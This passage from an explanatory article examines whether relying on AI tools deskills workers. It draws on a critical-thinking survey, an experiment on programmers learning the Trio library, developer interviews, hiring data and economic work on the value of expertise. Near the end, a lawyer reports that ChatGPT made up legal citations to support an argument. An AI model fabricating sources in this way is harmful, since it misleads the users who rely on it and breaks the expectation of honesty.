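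The researchers first showed participants examples of critical thinking, such as checking the tone of an email or the accuracy of computer code. Participants then said whether they had thought critically during each task. They also rated how AI had changed the effort needed for six mental activities, ranging from recalling facts to judging quality, on a five-point scale from "much less effort" to "much more effort".

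They reported thinking critically in 59% of the tasks, and less often when they were confident that AI could do the task. Each extra point of confidence in AI, on a five-point scale, roughly halved the odds, which would lower a 59% chance of thinking critically to about 42%. People who were more confident in their own ability to do the task were more likely to report thinking critically.

Participants often skipped this scrutiny because the task seemed trivial or they lacked time. One sales representative said that having to meet a daily quota left little time to think about the results. Others wanted to check an answer but didn't know enough about the subject. Participants were more careful when they feared the consequences of a mistake. One who used ChatGPT to write a pharmacist's professional development documents checked them carefully because an error could lead to suspension.

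Less scrutiny is reasonable if the AI is reliable and little depends on the answer. The survey did not measure whether the AI was right or whether participants missed its mistakes, so its results could reflect justified trust or carelessness. It also cannot show that confidence in AI caused people to think less. Lee and colleagues found that some participants confused putting in less effort with thinking less critically.

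More importantly for the question of deskilling, the survey measured reported effort, not ability. Participants didn't have to repeat the tasks without AI, so those who skipped a check might still have been able to do it.

Lee and colleagues fear that ability could decline later. They draw on *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper in which Lisanne Bainbridge argued that when machines take over routine cases, people get out of practice for the exceptions they still have to handle. Microsoft Research reports that people naturally check AI output more thoroughly when the stakes are high. If Bainbridge is right, that may not be enough, because someone who never checks minor work may be bad at checking important work.

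### Programmers learning something new

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people learn from a task when AI helps them do it. Both did the work at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a code library for programs that handle several operations at once.

The participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two coding tasks with Trio, working as fast as they could. Half had a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the full solution if they asked. The others had only the instructions and web search. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors.

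In the first pilot study, 35% of the comparison group used AI even though they were supposed to work alone. The researchers switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

According to Anthropic, the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it 67%. In the paper, the difference is 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than the 17 implied by Anthropic's averages. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations, enough to move a programmer from the middle of the group without AI to about its 23rd percentile. The AI users finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance.

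The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. The median participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the median participant with AI. Shen and Tamkin think people learned by fixing these errors themselves.

The average doesn't show the large differences in how people used the chatbot. Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six groups.

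| How they used AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
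| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

Programmers who asked the chatbot only about concepts scored about as well as those without AI. Like the students in the Turkish trial whose chatbot gave hints, they seem to have avoided the harm without learning more. But participants chose how to use the chatbot, and more curious or capable programmers may have asked better questions. The groups are also tiny, and the highest average comes from two people.

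The participants were new to Trio, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. Tom Smykowski, a critic quoted by InfoQ (2026), said the study shows how AI affects learning unfamiliar things, not how it affects programmers in general. The study lasted about an hour, and none of the participants needed to know Trio for a job. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents, which require even less from the user than a chatbot does, to reduce learning further, but they did not test any.

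*Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) draws on interviews with 13 junior software developers about using AI at work. Twelve described asking AI the questions about how to write something that developers would once have asked senior colleagues. They still asked those colleagues about business rules, project conventions and the overall design of the software. Most participants thought they learned less deeply with AI, though the study did not test their skills. They may also have benefited, because their conversations with senior colleagues could now focus on matters that are harder to look up.

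### Jobs that beginners never get

Someone who is never hired cannot learn on the job. ThePrint's *A college degree no longer helps you find a job faster* reports that white-collar hiring in the United States has slowed, and that the slowdown has affected young workers most. It cites research from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, which found that young college-educated workers used to find jobs faster than those with only a high school education, but now find them at about the same rate. These findings do not show that AI is responsible.

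Hiring figures also count jobs rather than skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that experiments can measure what people learn but include few people, while data on AI use cover many people but do not show what they learned. Neither source can yet show whether AI is reducing skills across the workforce.

### When losing a skill matters economically

A worker can lose a skill and still earn more. David Autor and Neil Thompson argue in *Expertise* (2025) that automation can raise or lower the value of the work left to people, depending on whether that work requires more or less expertise than before.

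In lecture slides that share the paper's title, Autor and Thompson (2026) say that expertise has economic value only if it achieves something people will pay for and is scarce. Crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but far fewer people can work as controllers. In the United States, the median crossing guard earns $36,370 a year and the median controller earns $137,380.

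Bookkeeping shows how automation can raise pay. Between 1980 and 2018, computers took over many of the simpler tasks that bookkeepers and accounting clerks did. Employment in these jobs fell by a third, but real hourly wages rose by nearly 40%, according to MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*. The remaining work needed more expertise, so fewer people could do it. Bookkeepers may well have become slower at adding up figures, but employers no longer paid them for that.

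If a machine takes over the hardest part of a job, more people can do the rest. That may lower the pay of existing experts but give others a chance to do the work. Autor and Thompson (2026) suggest in *Beyond Job Displacement* that AI could let more workers, with suitable training, do valuable work in fields such as health care, law and software development.

If AI writes most of the code and people must still find its errors, debugging becomes a larger part of a programmer's job, and Shen and Tamkin's AI users did worst at debugging. If AI becomes better than people at finding its own errors, a programmer who never learned to debug may lose little.

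Pay doesn't fully show whether a loss of skill matters. If AI does the simple tasks beginners used to practise on, fewer people may become experts. Existing experts could then earn more because they are harder to replace, while employers and customers struggle to find anyone with the skill.

### Can deskilling be harmless?

People can do without some practice if a tool is reliable, as with calculators. Bhuta, who commented on the colonoscopy study for The Hospitalist, said that millions of machines have "de-skilled" people in small ways and that society has mostly benefited. He thinks AI may be different because it can also take over attention, creativity and reason. He asks which of these tasks people want to give up and whether the gain is worth it.

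The part of Jarow's chatbot article most relevant to workers is his warning against assuming that handing work to machines is harmless, though he makes no claim about a particular occupation. The Polish study and the Trio experiment both give reasons for caution, but neither shows that relying on AI usually does harm. Neither study tested Jarow's separate concern about predictable language.

Losing a skill does less harm if the tool is always available and works at least as well as the person did. The Polish centres did not clearly meet either condition. After they introduced AI, doctors did nearly half of colonoscopies without it, and even with it they found adenomas no more often than before. If deskilling caused the decline in detection, the AI did not make up for it.

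New skills may make up for the loss of old ones. Lee and colleagues found that people who use AI spend less effort gathering information and producing work, and more on checking answers and fitting them to the task. But Buçinca warned that checking can depend on the old skills. One lawyer in the survey had to verify the laws ChatGPT cited because it tended to make things up to support the argument, and verifying them takes legal knowledge.
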